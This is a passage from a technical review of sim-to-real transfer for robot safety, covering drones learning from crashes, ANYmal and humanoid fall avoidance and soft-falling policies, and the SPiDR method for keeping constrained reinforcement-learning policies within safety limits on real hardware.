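- *Quality of the scan.* In *R2S-EGO* (2026), humanoid policies trained in one reconstruction of a real scene fell from 87% success in simulation to 10% on the real robot. With a better reconstruction, they fell only from 98% to 82.5%. Each real figure comes from 40 trials of a task involving a chair.

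### Learning from 11,500 real crashes

In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) crashed a real drone instead of a simulated one. They argued that CAD2RL's test sites were mostly empty corridors, where a drone can steer by the lines of the walls alone, and that a simulator reproduces those lines well. They expected the gap between simulation and reality to be much wider in cluttered rooms.

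The team used a Parrot AR Drone 2.0, a hobby model with a protective hull that was cheap to replace. The drone took off, picked a random direction and flew straight until it hit something. Then it returned to its starting point and picked another direction. In 40 hours of flying across 20 indoor environments, it crashed 11,500 times. After a first round of random flights, the team used the partly trained policy to fly the drone, so the new crashes showed where that policy still failed.

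The crashes also provided the labels for training. An accelerometer detected each impact. The team labelled the images from the start of each flight as safe and the last ones before the impact as unsafe, and discarded those in between. A network then learned to predict from a single image whether flying straight ahead was safe. The program steers by applying this network to the whole image and to its left and right parts. While the way ahead looks safe, the drone flies forward, bearing towards the safer side. Otherwise, it turns on the spot until the way is clear.

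Gandhi and colleagues compared this policy with one that steered by estimating depth from the camera image, and with human pilots who saw only the drone's camera feed. Each flew five times at each of six sites. The table gives the average distance before a collision.

| Test site | Depth estimation | Trained on crashes | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a glass door | 3.1 m | 27.9 m | 84.0 m |
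| Office floor (seen in training) | 14.0 m | 54.0 m | 99.9 m |
| Building entrance (seen in training) | 13.4 m | 42.3 m | 119.6 m |
| Narrow hallway | 24.9 m | 115.2 m | 95.7 m |
| Same hallway with chairs | 25.5 m | 86.9 m | 69.3 m |
| Wean Hall | 11.6 m | 22.4 m | 70.6 m |

The crash-trained policy beat depth estimation everywhere and beat the human pilots in the narrow hallway, with and without chairs. In the corridor with the glass door, it flew nine times as far as the depth method, which tended to overestimate the distance to glass. The policy had not been trained in that corridor, but its training had included crashes into glass, and the team suggests that it learned some visual sign of glass from them.

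Most of these distances are longer than CAD2RL's, but they come from different drones, buildings and rules for ending a flight. Neither team flew the other's policy, so the two experiments do not establish whether a drone learns more from simulated or real crashes. In *Drone Uses AI and 11,500 Crashes to Learn How to Fly*, a report for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Ackerman also leaves open whether crashing works better than learning without crashes. He points out that the clear advantage of crashing is that the drone can collect and label its own data. That advantage depends on crashes being cheap and harmless, which they are not for a car or a large robot.

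### Adding an hour of real flight

Levine's group later combined simulated and real experience in *Generalization through Simulation* (Kang, Belkhale and colleagues, 2019), using a 27-gram drone with a small greyscale camera. The simulator contained 3D scans of real buildings but treated the drone as a moving point, with no air currents or drift. A policy trained only in this simulator, with a reward of −1 for each collision, lasted a median of 16.5 seconds in a real hallway before it crashed. At the drone's fixed speed of 0.3 m per second, that is about 5 m, or 19% of the hallway.

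Kang and colleagues then gathered one hour of real flight data in a different hallway. They kept the image-processing part of the network as trained in simulation, and used the real data to train a new part that predicts the results of the drone's movements. The combined policy typically flew the whole hallway, with a median flight time of 85.8 seconds. A policy trained only on the real data lasted 7.8 seconds. Continuing to train the policy from simulation on the real data made it worse, with a median of 6.0 seconds.

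In three harder tests (a tilted camera, a curved hallway and a zigzag hallway), the simulation-only policy failed all five attempts at each. The combined policy succeeded in four, three and four of five attempts, respectively. The samples are small, but the results suggest that what the network had learned about recognizing obstacles transferred better than what it had learned about flying. This difference is probably larger for a very light drone, because air currents move it more.

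The combined policy still hit a glass door in the curved hallway. The hour of real-world data had included no glass doors, and many of those in the simulator had no solid surface, so the simulated drone could fly through them. This is worse than leaving glass doors out of the simulator, because the policy learned that they were harmless.

### Camera-based avoidance in 2026

Policies trained only in simulation now avoid simple obstacles on several kinds of real machine, but the tests remain small. In one of the newest, from September 2026, Amano and Azumi trained a powered wheelchair to drive around a cardboard box in a corridor using only 64 × 64 pixel camera images (*Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility*). A collision subtracted 50 points and ended the episode, while reaching the goal added 100.

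To make the simulation realistic, they tuned the simulated wheelchair's friction, slip and other settings to match recordings of the real one. This cut its average position error from 85 cm to 11 cm on a figure-eight course that they had not used for tuning. They also built a simulated copy of the real test corridor, then varied the image colours, the wheelchair's starting position and the position of the box during training.

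The real wheelchair avoided the box in every trial, with no further training. It started to turn at different points depending on whether the box was 2 m or 3 m away, which suggests that it was responding to the box rather than repeating a memorized path. But Amano and Azumi do not state how many trials they ran, so readers cannot use the perfect record to put an upper limit on the failure rate. The test also used only one corridor, one type of obstacle and a top speed of 0.3 m per second. It shows that avoidance can transfer when the simulator closely matches the test site, but it is weak evidence of transfer to other sites.

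Drone studies that report their trial counts have found that performance drops in new or cluttered surroundings. In *GaussFly*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a drone with an ordinary colour camera in photorealistic reconstructions of a real room, randomly varying the lighting and colour. The real drone reached its goal in 80% of 20 flights in that room and 65% of 20 flights in an unfamiliar room. In a simulated version of the second room, it had succeeded 84% of the time under a stricter definition of success. The real drone also relied on an external tracking system to measure its position, which most buildings do not have.

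*Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026) tested a drone with an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of full images. The drone did all its computing on board and reached its goal without touching anything in 5 of 5 flights among poles, 5 of 6 in a second arena and 4 of 6 in the densest arena. Both crashes in the densest arena happened in tight clutter, where the policy had also tended to fail in simulation. In this case, failures in simulation correctly indicated where the real drone would crash, which is useful for safety.

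Other recent tests are narrower. *Learning Event-based Obstacle Avoidance via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) flew a drone around a single stationary obstacle in one indoor space, varying the lighting and the obstacle's position. *PILOT* (2026) tested flights at one indoor and two outdoor sites, including about 15 m through a wood, and presents them as evidence of feasibility, not a guarantee. The drone in *AirGym* (2025) had a depth camera, which makes the task easier because the policy does not have to infer distance from colours and shapes. It dodged balls and cubes thrown at 10 to 15 m per second in over 90% of more than 20 trials.

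Like CAD2RL's texture experiment, some studies still don't let the policy steer. In *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026), a new training method raised a corridor policy's accuracy on recorded images from 47% to 91%. Accuracy on recordings can understate how well a policy would steer, because a turn to the left may avoid an obstacle just as well as the "correct" turn to the right. It can also overstate it, because one wrong choice on a moving robot can lead to views that the recordings never included.

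Glass is a hazard even for robots that do not learn avoidance in simulation. In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (Chua, Scicluna and Paul, 2026), Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, searched for objects on a university floor. It used a depth camera to map obstacles and planned paths around them. In 2 of 66 trials, the camera did not detect an office's glass wall, and the planner chose a path through it. Spot's built-in collision detection also did not react, and an operator had to stop the robot before it reached the glass.

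## Walking robots and falls

A legged robot can run into things, as drones and wheelchairs do, but it can also fall on an empty floor because it has to keep its balance at every step. To teach balance, engineers usually end a simulated episode when the robot's body hits the ground, and subtract reward when any part other than a foot touches the ground. They add random pushes, slippery patches and varied masses so that the simulated robot loses its balance in many ways.

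The best-documented example is ANYmal, a dog-sized, four-legged robot. Researchers at ETH Zurich and their partners trained it in simulation for three studies between 2019 and 2022, each on harder ground than the last.

### Four minutes of motor data

In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues trained ANYmal to walk and run on flat ground. Each episode lasted six seconds but ended early, with a penalty of 1, if the robot's body hit the ground or a joint went past its limit. Other penalties discouraged violent movement. At full strength, these penalties made standing still the easiest way to score well, so the team started them at 30% of their final size and raised them during training.

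The simulated body came from the robot's design files, which the team expected to be wrong by up to about 20%. To allow for this, they trained on 30 versions of ANYmal, varying the mass of each part by up to 15% and shifting the joints and centres of mass by up to 2 cm.

The motors were harder to simulate. Each joint combines an electric motor, gears, a spring and several layers of control software, so the turning force arrives late and differs from the policy's command. The team therefore had the real robot make stepping movements for just under four minutes while they disturbed it by hand, which produced more than a million samples across the 12 joints. They trained a small neural network on these samples to predict each joint's turning force from its recent motion, and used it in the simulator in place of a conventional motor model.

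Hwangbo's team also trained one policy with ideal motors that respond instantly and another with a hand-built motor model tuned for more than a week. With either policy, the real robot's legs shook violently and it fell before completing a step. With the policy trained on the learned motor model, it walked for five minutes without a failure. All three policies were trained to avoid falls in the same way, but this training helped the real robot only when the simulated motors behaved like the real ones.

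The team trained another policy to get up after a fall. After they relaxed a limit on joint speed, the real robot got up from all nine awkward positions they placed it in, including one that was almost upside down. The policies also kept working through three months of heavy use, during which the robot gained about 2 kg of equipment and a new drive with a spring three times as stiff.

### A teacher that knows the ground

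Rough ground is harder to walk on than a flat floor because the robot cannot directly measure how slippery or firm the ground is. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, dealt with this by training two policies, a teacher and a student. The teacher exists only in the simulator, where it receives the shape of the ground around each foot, the friction, the contact forces and the strength of any push. With this information, it trains by reinforcement learning in about 12 hours.

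The student receives only what the real robot can measure: the command to move, the positions and speeds of its joints, and the motion and tilt of its body. It has no camera. As the student walks in the simulator, the teacher's network computes the action it would have taken at each moment, and the student learns to imitate those actions from the last two seconds of its own measurements. When the team trained a similar network without a teacher, it never learned to balance.

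The terrain became harder as the policy improved. The program generated hills, steps and stairs, and scored each terrain by how much of the time the robot moved in the commanded direction at more than 0.2 m per second. It favoured terrains with scores between 50% and 90%. On terrain chosen at random, the robot often failed so early that it learned little. The reward also included a penalty for each contact between the ground and a part other than a foot. The penalty for one such contact was 40% of the reward in a step for walking forward at full speed.

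Every simulated surface was rigid, but the real robot walked through mud, snow, streams and thick vegetation without failing in any outdoor trial. An earlier hand-designed controller failed often in the same forest. The learned policy also controlled two robots without failure during four 60-minute missions in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US government competition in underground search where nobody could touch the robots to help them.

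The simulator did not include mud or bushes, but a robot without a camera encounters these only as slips, trapped feet and unexpected forces, all of which were part of the training. Lee and colleagues tested what the student's network had inferred by training a second network to read it out. In dense vegetation, the readout showed a force pushing against the direction of travel, much like one of the simulated pushes. On a wet whiteboard, the estimated friction dropped as soon as the first foot slipped.

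The robot gets no such signal from a cliff until it has stepped over the edge. Lee and colleagues say their robot would walk off one if told to. The policy only moves the legs, and a person or a separate navigation program directs the robot.

### An alpine hike without a fall

In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave the walking policy a height map of the ground, which the robot builds from depth cameras or laser scans. Such maps are often wrong. Snow can leave them blank, tall grass looks solid, and a reflective floor can appear as a trench. Any of these errors could make the robot fall if its policy relied completely on the map.

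The team therefore deliberately corrupted the student's map. The map had ordinary noise in 60% of training episodes, had large height errors in 30%, and was almost useless in 10%. The student learned to use the map when it matched the readings from the robot's legs and to rely on those readings otherwise. When the researchers covered the real robot's sensors, it bumped into the first stair, adjusted its steps and climbed the rest.

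Learned avoidance was especially clear when Miki and colleagues placed wooden steps of increasing height in front of the robot, with ten trials at each height. The robot reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm but hesitated to walk forward when steps were above 32 cm. They attribute this hesitation to training, in which steps that high were at or beyond the robot's physical limits and likely to lead to penalties.

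| Study | Trial on the real robot | Falls or failures |
|---|---|---|
| Hwangbo and colleagues | Five minutes of walking on flat ground | 0 |
| Lee and colleagues | Four 60-minute competition missions | 0 |
| Miki and colleagues | 2.2 km mountain hike with 120 m of climbing | 0 |
| Miki and colleagues | More than 1,700 m underground, shared by four robots | 0 |

The hike took 78 minutes. The robot stopped only for people to reattach a shoe and change its batteries, not because of any error by the policy.

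The hike and the underground courses total about 3.9 km, with no falls. If a fall was equally likely at every metre, the true rate could be as high as one fall every 1.3 km, at 95% confidence. It is probably lower, because the team also reports no falls in its other outdoor trials, though it does not give their total length. The record is still far better than that of the indoor drones, several of which hit something within 30 m on average.

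The ANYmal policies practised only on simulated falls. Their ability to avoid falls transferred to real robots because the engineers had used real machines to find out where the simulators were wrong. Lee's team trained a motor network for each generation of the robot, and Miki's simulator also used a motor model of this kind. Miki's team modelled the map errors on failures they often met in the field. They also had to rebuild the simulated stairs, because the policy had learned to exploit the slightly sloping risers and then did poorly on real stairs.

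### Falls and finishers in humanoid races

Two-legged robots are harder to keep upright because they balance a tall body on a small base. Beijing has held two half-marathons (about 21 km) for them. In the 2025 race, only 6 of the 21 robots finished, and according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A humanoid robot just beat the human world record*, many regularly fell, lost their heads or spun out of control. *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) adds that operators had to guide the robots throughout and every finisher took more than two and a half hours.

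The robots in the April 2026 race were much faster. The winner, made by the phone company Honor, navigated by itself and finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds, faster than the human world record. A remote-controlled Honor robot finished sooner, in 48 minutes 19 seconds, but the rules multiplied remote-controlled times by 1.2. *Humanoid robot wins half marathon* (Tao, Chen and Niu) reports that 47 of the 102 teams finished, 18 with autonomous robots and 29 with remote-controlled ones.

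The completion rate rose from 29% to 46%, but this is weaker evidence than the speed. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than 10% of the time between two equally reliable fields of these sizes. Tao and colleagues do not say how many starting teams had autonomous robots, so it is unclear whether autonomous or remote-controlled robots were more likely to finish.

These figures measure balance only indirectly. An operator with a remote control normally chooses the robot's speed and direction while software on the robot keeps it upright, so a remote-controlled robot that finishes can also be evidence of learned balance. Tao and colleagues report how many robots finished, but not how many fell or the reasons for the 55 failures, and a robot can drop out without falling. Daily Sabah's *Humanoid robot outpaces humans in half-marathon Beijing race* describes two mishaps, a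 robot that fell flat at the start line and another that bumped into a barrier, but does not give their causes.

Overheating is one likely hardware cause of falls. Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) reports on Tien Kung Omni, a humanoid that won a 400-metre race in August 2026 with its hands held up near its face. Its engineers had planned a human arm swing, but training with simulated rewards produced this posture instead. According to one engineer, swinging the arms fast would have overheated the shoulders before the finish. He said that in a half-marathon, the concern is the hip joints. If a hip motor overheats and the robot collapses, the cause may be poor cooling rather than what the policy learned about balance.

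The same Games had 2,056 robots and 1,301 matches, according to People's Daily Online's *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026). Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* describes both broken records and mishaps. Humanoids clearly improved between 2025 and 2026, but none of these reports gives falls per kilometre, so their fall rates can't be compared with ANYmal's.

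### Training robots to fall softly

When training episodes end at a fall, the policy gets no practice at falling, so it does not learn how to respond once a fall is unavoidable. Several groups now train a separate policy for that situation.

Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, built such a system for the Unitree G1, a humanoid that weighs about 35 kg. A small network watches the robot's sensors and predicts when a fall has become unavoidable, about 0.4 seconds before impact on average. A second policy then takes over and tries to limit the damage. The main part of its penalty is

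$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} w_i F_i \;+\; 0.3\,\max_i\,(w_i F_i)$$

where $F_i$ is the impact force on body part $i$, $N$ is the number of parts in contact, and $w_i$ is a weight for how vulnerable the part is. The weight is 1,000 for the head and hands, 1 for parts such as the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for the torso, thighs and elbows. A blow to the head therefore costs as much as a blow 2,000 times as hard to the torso. Further penalties limit the strain on the joints.

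Meng and colleagues identified six causes of falls in tests on real hardware: sensor noise, pushes, slips, trips, delays, and differences between the robot and its model. They simulated these causes in combinations based on how often they had occurred together, and recorded 81,920 falls. Training on these realistic falls seems to have helped a great deal. After a first stage that started from random poses, the robot still hit its head or hands in 43% of test falls. After a second stage that added the realistic falls, it did so in 0.7%. The second stage also used a more detailed model of the robot's body, which may explain part of the improvement. The test falls came from the same procedure as the training falls.

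The paper's main result is that its new policy cut peak contact force by 68% across more than 5,000 simulated falls, compared with a robot that keeps trying to walk as it hits the ground. That baseline is easy to beat, since just holding a standing pose reduced the force by 22% in the same simulation.

Meng and colleagues pushed the real G1, tripped it at a run and had it step off a 30 cm platform. Peak impulse, or force added up over time, was 286 newton-seconds during a tenth of a second with the new policy and 367 when the joints went nearly limp, a reduction of 22%. The reduction in simulation was 18%, although the team measured impulse over a shorter period there. On this comparison, the benefit transferred well, but it was much smaller than 68%. The team does not state how many real falls it measured, so the precision of the 22% is unknown.

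A false alarm from the fall predictor can also do harm, because it makes the robot throw itself to the ground. The predictor wrongly classified 0.06% of stable moments as falls. Since it runs 50 times per second, evenly spread errors would cause a needless fall about every 33 seconds. The true rate in ordinary walking should be far lower, because the test data came from robots that were being disturbed and about to fall. The real push tests produced no false alarms.

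Strauch, Müller and colleagues at Disney Research used real damage to set the penalties in *Robot Crash Course* (2025). In earlier experiments, their two-legged robot had suffered most damage to the head, followed by the shoulders and elbows, so they gave the head a weight of 4, the shoulders 3, the elbows 2, and the pelvis and legs 1. The penalty squares the weighted force, so a blow to the head is penalized 16 times as much as the same blow to the pelvis.

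They then knocked the real robot off balance with a stick and had it fall into ten different poses chosen by artists. The same 16.2 kg robot went through all the tests with no noticeable damage. The team measured impact forces only in simulation, so we don't know how much softer the real falls were. When they assigned a high weight to protecting a battery pack on the simulated robot's back, the force on it in the worst 5% of falls dropped from at least 3,322 newtons to at least 811.

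Other groups have tried different designs:

- Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, train one policy to keep its balance, fall safely and get up again, starting from five human demonstrations. They penalize collisions, changes of momentum and sudden changes of force, and they do not end the episode at a fall. A policy trained only on complete falls would treat every stumble as one, so they also join the start of a fall to a later part of the recovery. They report lower impact forces in tests that included a real G1.
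- *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) combines soft padding with a policy that imitates expert falls and turns the robot so that the padded parts land first.
- *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a policy that learned to brace the upper arm in a triangle and spread the legs. It protects the torso as well as the head, whereas SafeFall uses the torso to absorb the impact.

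As the disagreement over the torso shows, the designer decides what counts as damage. More practice in simulation will not correct a penalty weight that is wrong for the real robot, but the designer will correct it after a few parts break.

### Why falls are a favourable case

Falls are unusually easy to learn about in simulation. An untrained walking policy falls almost immediately, so training includes many falls even if no one plans for them. Other hazards, such as floodwater or glass doors, appear in a simulator only if someone adds them.

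If a training episode ends when the robot's body touches the ground, the simulator needs accurate physics only up to that point. Simulated impact forces can be badly wrong. Strauch's team had to cap them at 10,000 newtons during training because the physics engine sometimes produced absurd values. These errors matter much less for a policy learning to avoid falls than for one learning to fall softly.

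Most important, a robot usually survives a real fall, so researchers can learn from it. When ANYmal fell at its first step, Hwangbo's team learned that the motor models were wrong and could try again with a better one. Strauch's team learned from broken parts which ones to protect, and Meng's team learned from hardware tests what makes a robot fall. Gandhi's drone experiment also depended on crashes costing little, but it used them to train the policy directly, not to correct a simulator.

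This advantage shrinks as robots get bigger. A G1 is about twice as heavy and 1.5 times as tall as Disney's robot, so it has to absorb roughly three times as much energy when it topples, assuming their centers of mass are at similar relative heights. Meng and colleagues warn that one uncontrolled fall can wreck a full-size humanoid's sensors and motors. A robot that falls on a person may injure them even if it lands on its best-protected side, and none of the penalties in SafeFall or *Robot Crash Course* accounts for people nearby.

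This kind of correction also doesn't work for some falls. SafeFall works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, although Meng and colleagues note that stairs and ledges often cause the worst damage. Miki's robot senses the terrain, but it might still step off a narrow cliff, because its map has no data for ground hidden behind the edge and the policy treats the surface as continuous. Miki's team suggests training a policy to recognize such hidden areas or to test uncertain ground with a foot. Engineers could train both behaviors in simulation, but they could not realistically correct the simulator by having robots repeatedly walk off real cliffs.

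## Safety limits met in simulation and broken on real robots

The ANYmal policies learned to stay upright because falling cost them reward. An engineer can also keep safety out of the reward and set a limit instead. At each step the robot then receives a reward and a separate cost, and training looks for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its expected total cost within a budget $d$:

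$$\max_{\pi}\;J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)\le d$$

Here $C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of an episode, with later costs discounted in the same way as later rewards. With this safety constraint, nobody has to decide how much reward to subtract for a collision, but during training the limit can be checked only in the simulator.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether policies that meet safety limits in simulation also meet them on real robots, using a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. On both, policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality. Policies trained with the paper's own method, Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization (SPiDR), met the limit in both settings.

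### What counted as unsafe

The two tasks had very different costs, and neither simply counted accidents.

| | Race car | Unitree Go1 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive to a goal past three obstacles | Walk and turn as commanded |
| Cost at each step | The car's kinetic energy while it is touching an obstacle, plus 1 if it is outside the arena | 1 if any joint is beyond 75% of its limit in either direction |
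| Real trials per policy | 5 | 10 |
| Domain randomization on the real machine | Over the limit | Over the limit |
| SPiDR on the real machine | Within the limit | Within the limit |

The car's cost measures something close to what most people would call a crash. It is based on kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed, so hitting an obstacle at twice the speed gives four times the cost, and a gentle touch adds very little.

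The Go1's cost is more of an early warning. If the joints move too far, the robot's legs can hit each other, which can damage the hardware or make the robot fall. The team chose to limit joint angles partly because the real robot measures them accurately. But a joint at 80% of its limit does no harm by itself, and a fall adds nothing to the cost unless a joint also moves too far. The Go1 result therefore measures whether the robot keeps a safety margin, and only indirectly whether it avoids a catastrophe.

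With domain randomization, the Go1 still walked well, and its reward fell about as much from simulation to reality as it did with SPiDR. It kept its walking skill but broke the safety limit, which Kim had warned could happen in a survey of robot safety. The car, by contrast, also did worse at its task because it often overshot the goal, while the SPiDR policies drove more slowly and stopped in time.

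The Go1 result also held when the team switched to PPO, another widely used learning algorithm. They trained each method five times from different random starting points, so the result is unlikely to come from one lucky policy. The paper shows the real-world violations only in a chart, so their exact size is hard to state.

As and colleagues also tried RAMU on the Go1. This earlier method gives extra weight to bad outcomes when it estimates future rewards and costs. The robot followed its commands in about 12% of trials with RAMU and fell in the rest, whereas it completed every trial without falling with SPiDR. However, RAMU was trained in a single version of the simulator, with no domain randomization, and they think this is the main reason it failed. They suggest that RAMU might transfer better with randomization, but they did not test the combination. The falls are therefore better evidence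 for randomizing the simulator than for SPiDR's new component.

A limit on expected cost also allows some bad runs if enough good ones offset them. It guarantees that bad runs are rare only if the limit is low. For example, suppose each unsafe step adds 1 to a run's cost, with no discounting, and the expected total is at most 0.05. Any run with an unsafe step has a cost of at least 1, so at most 5% of runs can contain one.

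### How averaging hides real costs

Ordinary domain randomization with a constraint requires the policy to keep its *average* cost across the simulators within the limit. The real robot operates in only one environment, where the cost may be higher than that average.

Suppose a car has a budget of 10 and can take a fast route between some obstacles. It trains in ten simulators. In eight of them the tyres grip well and the fast route costs 5. In the other two the car slides and the route costs 20. The average is

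$$\frac{8\times 5+2\times 20}{10}=8$$

which is within the budget, so training allows the fast route. If the real floor is slippery, the real cost is 20, twice the budget. None of the simulators has to be wrong for this to happen, because two of the ten predicted the real cost correctly.

The simulators can also all be wrong in the same direction. If the real floor is more slippery than any simulated floor, even the simulator with the highest cost underestimates the real cost.

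Training makes both problems worse. A policy that maximizes reward will usually use its whole safety budget if doing so earns more reward, which leaves no margin for error. It will also exploit any simulator error that makes a manoeuvre look safer than it is.

Training on more varied simulations doesn't necessarily keep a policy within its safety limit. In a simulated version of the car task, As and colleagues widened the range of a throttle setting in stages, from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. Even with the widest range, policies trained with domain randomization broke the limit in the test simulator.

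### A bound on the real cost

As and colleagues prove that the real cost cannot exceed the average simulated cost by more than a certain amount, which depends on how wrong the simulators are:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho}\big[C_{\mu}(\pi)\big]\;+\;\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\bar{D}$$

The first term on the right is the quantity that ordinary domain randomization keeps below the budget. In the second term, $\bar{D}$ is the distance between the simulated and real outcomes of a single step, averaged over the situations that arise when the policy runs in the simulators. When outcomes are random, the distance used is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the simulated outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. $L$ is the most the expected future cost can change when the robot's state shifts by one unit.

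The proof bounds the error one step at a time. If the simulator puts the car 0.1 units from where it would really be, the expected cost from then on is wrong by at most $0.1L$. An error like this can occur at every step, and adding up the discounted errors gives the factor $\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.

Suppose there is also a slow route around the obstacles, with an average simulated cost of 3. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $L=2$, the multiplier is $0.9\times 2/0.1=18$. The fast route has a $\bar{D}$ of 0.7 because it involves hard braking and sharp turns, where the simulators are often wrong. The slow route has a $\bar{D}$ of 0.1.

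| Route | Average simulated cost | Allowance for simulator error | Upper bound on real cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8 | 18 × 0.7 = 12.6 | 20.6 |
| Slow | 3 | 18 × 0.1 = 1.8 | 4.8 |

Both routes stay within the budget of 10 in simulation, but the bound guarantees this in reality only for the slow route. The fast route could still be safe, since 20.6 is an upper limit and the actual value may be 10 or lower.

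### Adding a cost for disagreement

An engineer cannot calculate this bound before testing the real robot, because $\bar{D}$ and $L$ both depend on real physics. SPiDR replaces the unknown error with a measurable quantity, which is how much the randomized simulators' predictions of what happens next differ from one another.

At each training step, one simulator moves the robot as usual. Several others, with different friction, masses or motor strengths, start from the same state and apply the same action. SPiDR calculates the variance of their predictions for each part of the state, such as a position or a speed, and adds these variances together. It multiplies the sum by a fixed number $\lambda$ and adds the result to the cost:

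$$\tilde{c}(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\sum_{j}\operatorname{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big)$$

where $s'_{i,j}$ is simulator $i$'s prediction for part $j$ of the next state, and $n$ is the number of simulators compared. Training then continues as before, with the new cost in place of the old one and the same budget.

The team used $\lambda=45$ for a car policy that kept to the limit and still reached the goal. If the simulators disagree only about the car's position, measured in metres, a standard deviation of 1 cm adds 45 × 0.01² = 0.0045 to the cost of a step, and 10 cm adds 0.45. Because the added cost grows with the square of the disagreement, it strongly discourages large differences but has little effect on small ones.

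SPiDR treats disagreement between simulators as a danger in itself, whereas Kenton's lava agents averaged out disagreement between networks. SPiDR's approach works best where small differences in physics grow quickly. For a simulated pole balanced on a cart, the simulators disagreed most when the pole was nearly upright and the push was strong, which is when a slight error determines which way the pole falls.

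The method also requires little extra computation. In three simulated walking tasks, comparing eight simulators was enough to meet the safety limit, and comparing 32 slowed training only slightly. Many methods with formal guarantees instead search for the worst possible physics during training. This is harder, partly because the worst physics for reward and for safety may differ, and it usually requires rebuilding the training software.

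### Errors that every simulator shares

As and colleagues prove that a policy will keep to the limit on the real machine if the added cost is at least as large as the true allowance for simulator error. Whether SPiDR's substitute is large enough is a separate question. Their analysis of it gives, with high probability,

$$D_{\max}\;\le\;C_1\,v\;+\;C_2\,\varepsilon\;+\;\sqrt{\frac{C_3}{n}}\;+\;\frac{C_4}{n}$$

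where $D_{\max}$ is the largest error of any simulator for a given state and action, $v$ is the disagreement, and the $C$s are constants, apart from slowly growing factors of $n$. The last two terms shrink as the number of simulators grows. The number $\varepsilon$ limits how far real physics may be from the average of the simulators. No amount of simulation can shrink or measure this term, and the proof simply assumes that it is small.

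Simulators that all leave out the same effect can agree with each other and still be wrong. The paper's example of how domain randomization fails is a case of this. A robot chooses between two actions, A and B. Either may lead to a state where the robot stays, receiving a reward of 1 and incurring a cost of 1 at every step. With one choice of numbers, A leads there 55% of the time in every simulator and 60% of the time in reality, and B leads there 50% of the time in every simulator and 55% in reality. With a discount factor of 0.99, the state's total cost is 99, and the example sets the budget at 99 × 0.55 = 54.45. In simulation, A meets the budget exactly and earns more reward than B, so the policy picks A. In reality, A's expected cost is 99 × 0.60 = 59.4, which is over the budget.

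SPiDR's penalty cannot identify A as the dangerous action. All the simulators have the same probabilities, so their predictions differ only by chance. The variance is about 0.2475 for A and 0.25 for B, so the penalty is slightly larger for B, the safer action. A well-chosen $\lambda$ can still rule out A, but only by adding nearly the same penalty to both actions, much as a smaller budget would. If the simulators had no randomness, their predictions would agree and the penalty would be zero.

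Real simulators are less extreme than this, and one of the team's experiments suggests that disagreement between simulators can indirectly reveal some errors they share. The team trained a simulated car using simplified simulators that all ignored the forces between tyres and ground, then tested it in a more detailed simulator that included them. SPiDR was the only method tested that kept to the safety limit. It probably succeeded because the training simulators disagreed most during fast, hard manoeuvres, when the missing forces also matter most.

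That link depends on the task, though. If every simulator models glass doors as open space, as many did in the tiny drone's training, varying the drone's mass will not make their predictions about the door differ. SPiDR addresses fidelity errors that grow where the simulators' predictions differ more, but does little for hazards that nobody has simulated.

The proof also assumes that a small shift in the robot's state changes its expected future cost only slightly. This is reasonable for joint angles but less so near an obstacle, where moving the car a centimetre can turn a miss into a full-speed collision.

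### Choosing λ on the real machine

A large enough $\lambda$ compensates for many of these errors, so safety depends heavily on how it is chosen. To choose it, As and colleagues first measure the typical disagreement in simulation, then pick a range of $\lambda$ that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. They test the highest value in that range on the real machine and lower it step by step until the real cost is close to the budget.

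SPiDR needs no real data to train a policy, but the team used real trials to decide which setting to keep. They argue that if the starting setting is high enough, the first real trial is already safe and later trials only improve performance. To judge what is high enough, though, an engineer has to know roughly how inaccurate the simulator is.

This was a sensible way to tune a toy-sized car or a joint limit, because a small violation does little damage. It would not work for a hazard that must not happen even once, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, because lowering $\lambda$ until the real violation rate meets the limit requires letting violations happen.

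Tangri and Calliess (2026) raise a related objection in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*. SPiDR's guarantee covers the training procedure and the range of physics it assumes, but does not certify that a particular policy is safe where it will be deployed.

### Whether the extra caution costs too much

A policy that avoids everything uncertain might do nothing useful. In a web summary also called *SPiDR*, As, Unger and colleagues (2025) ask whether their method is "just safe" without really solving the task. They acknowledge in the paper that the penalty can steer a policy away from situations that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

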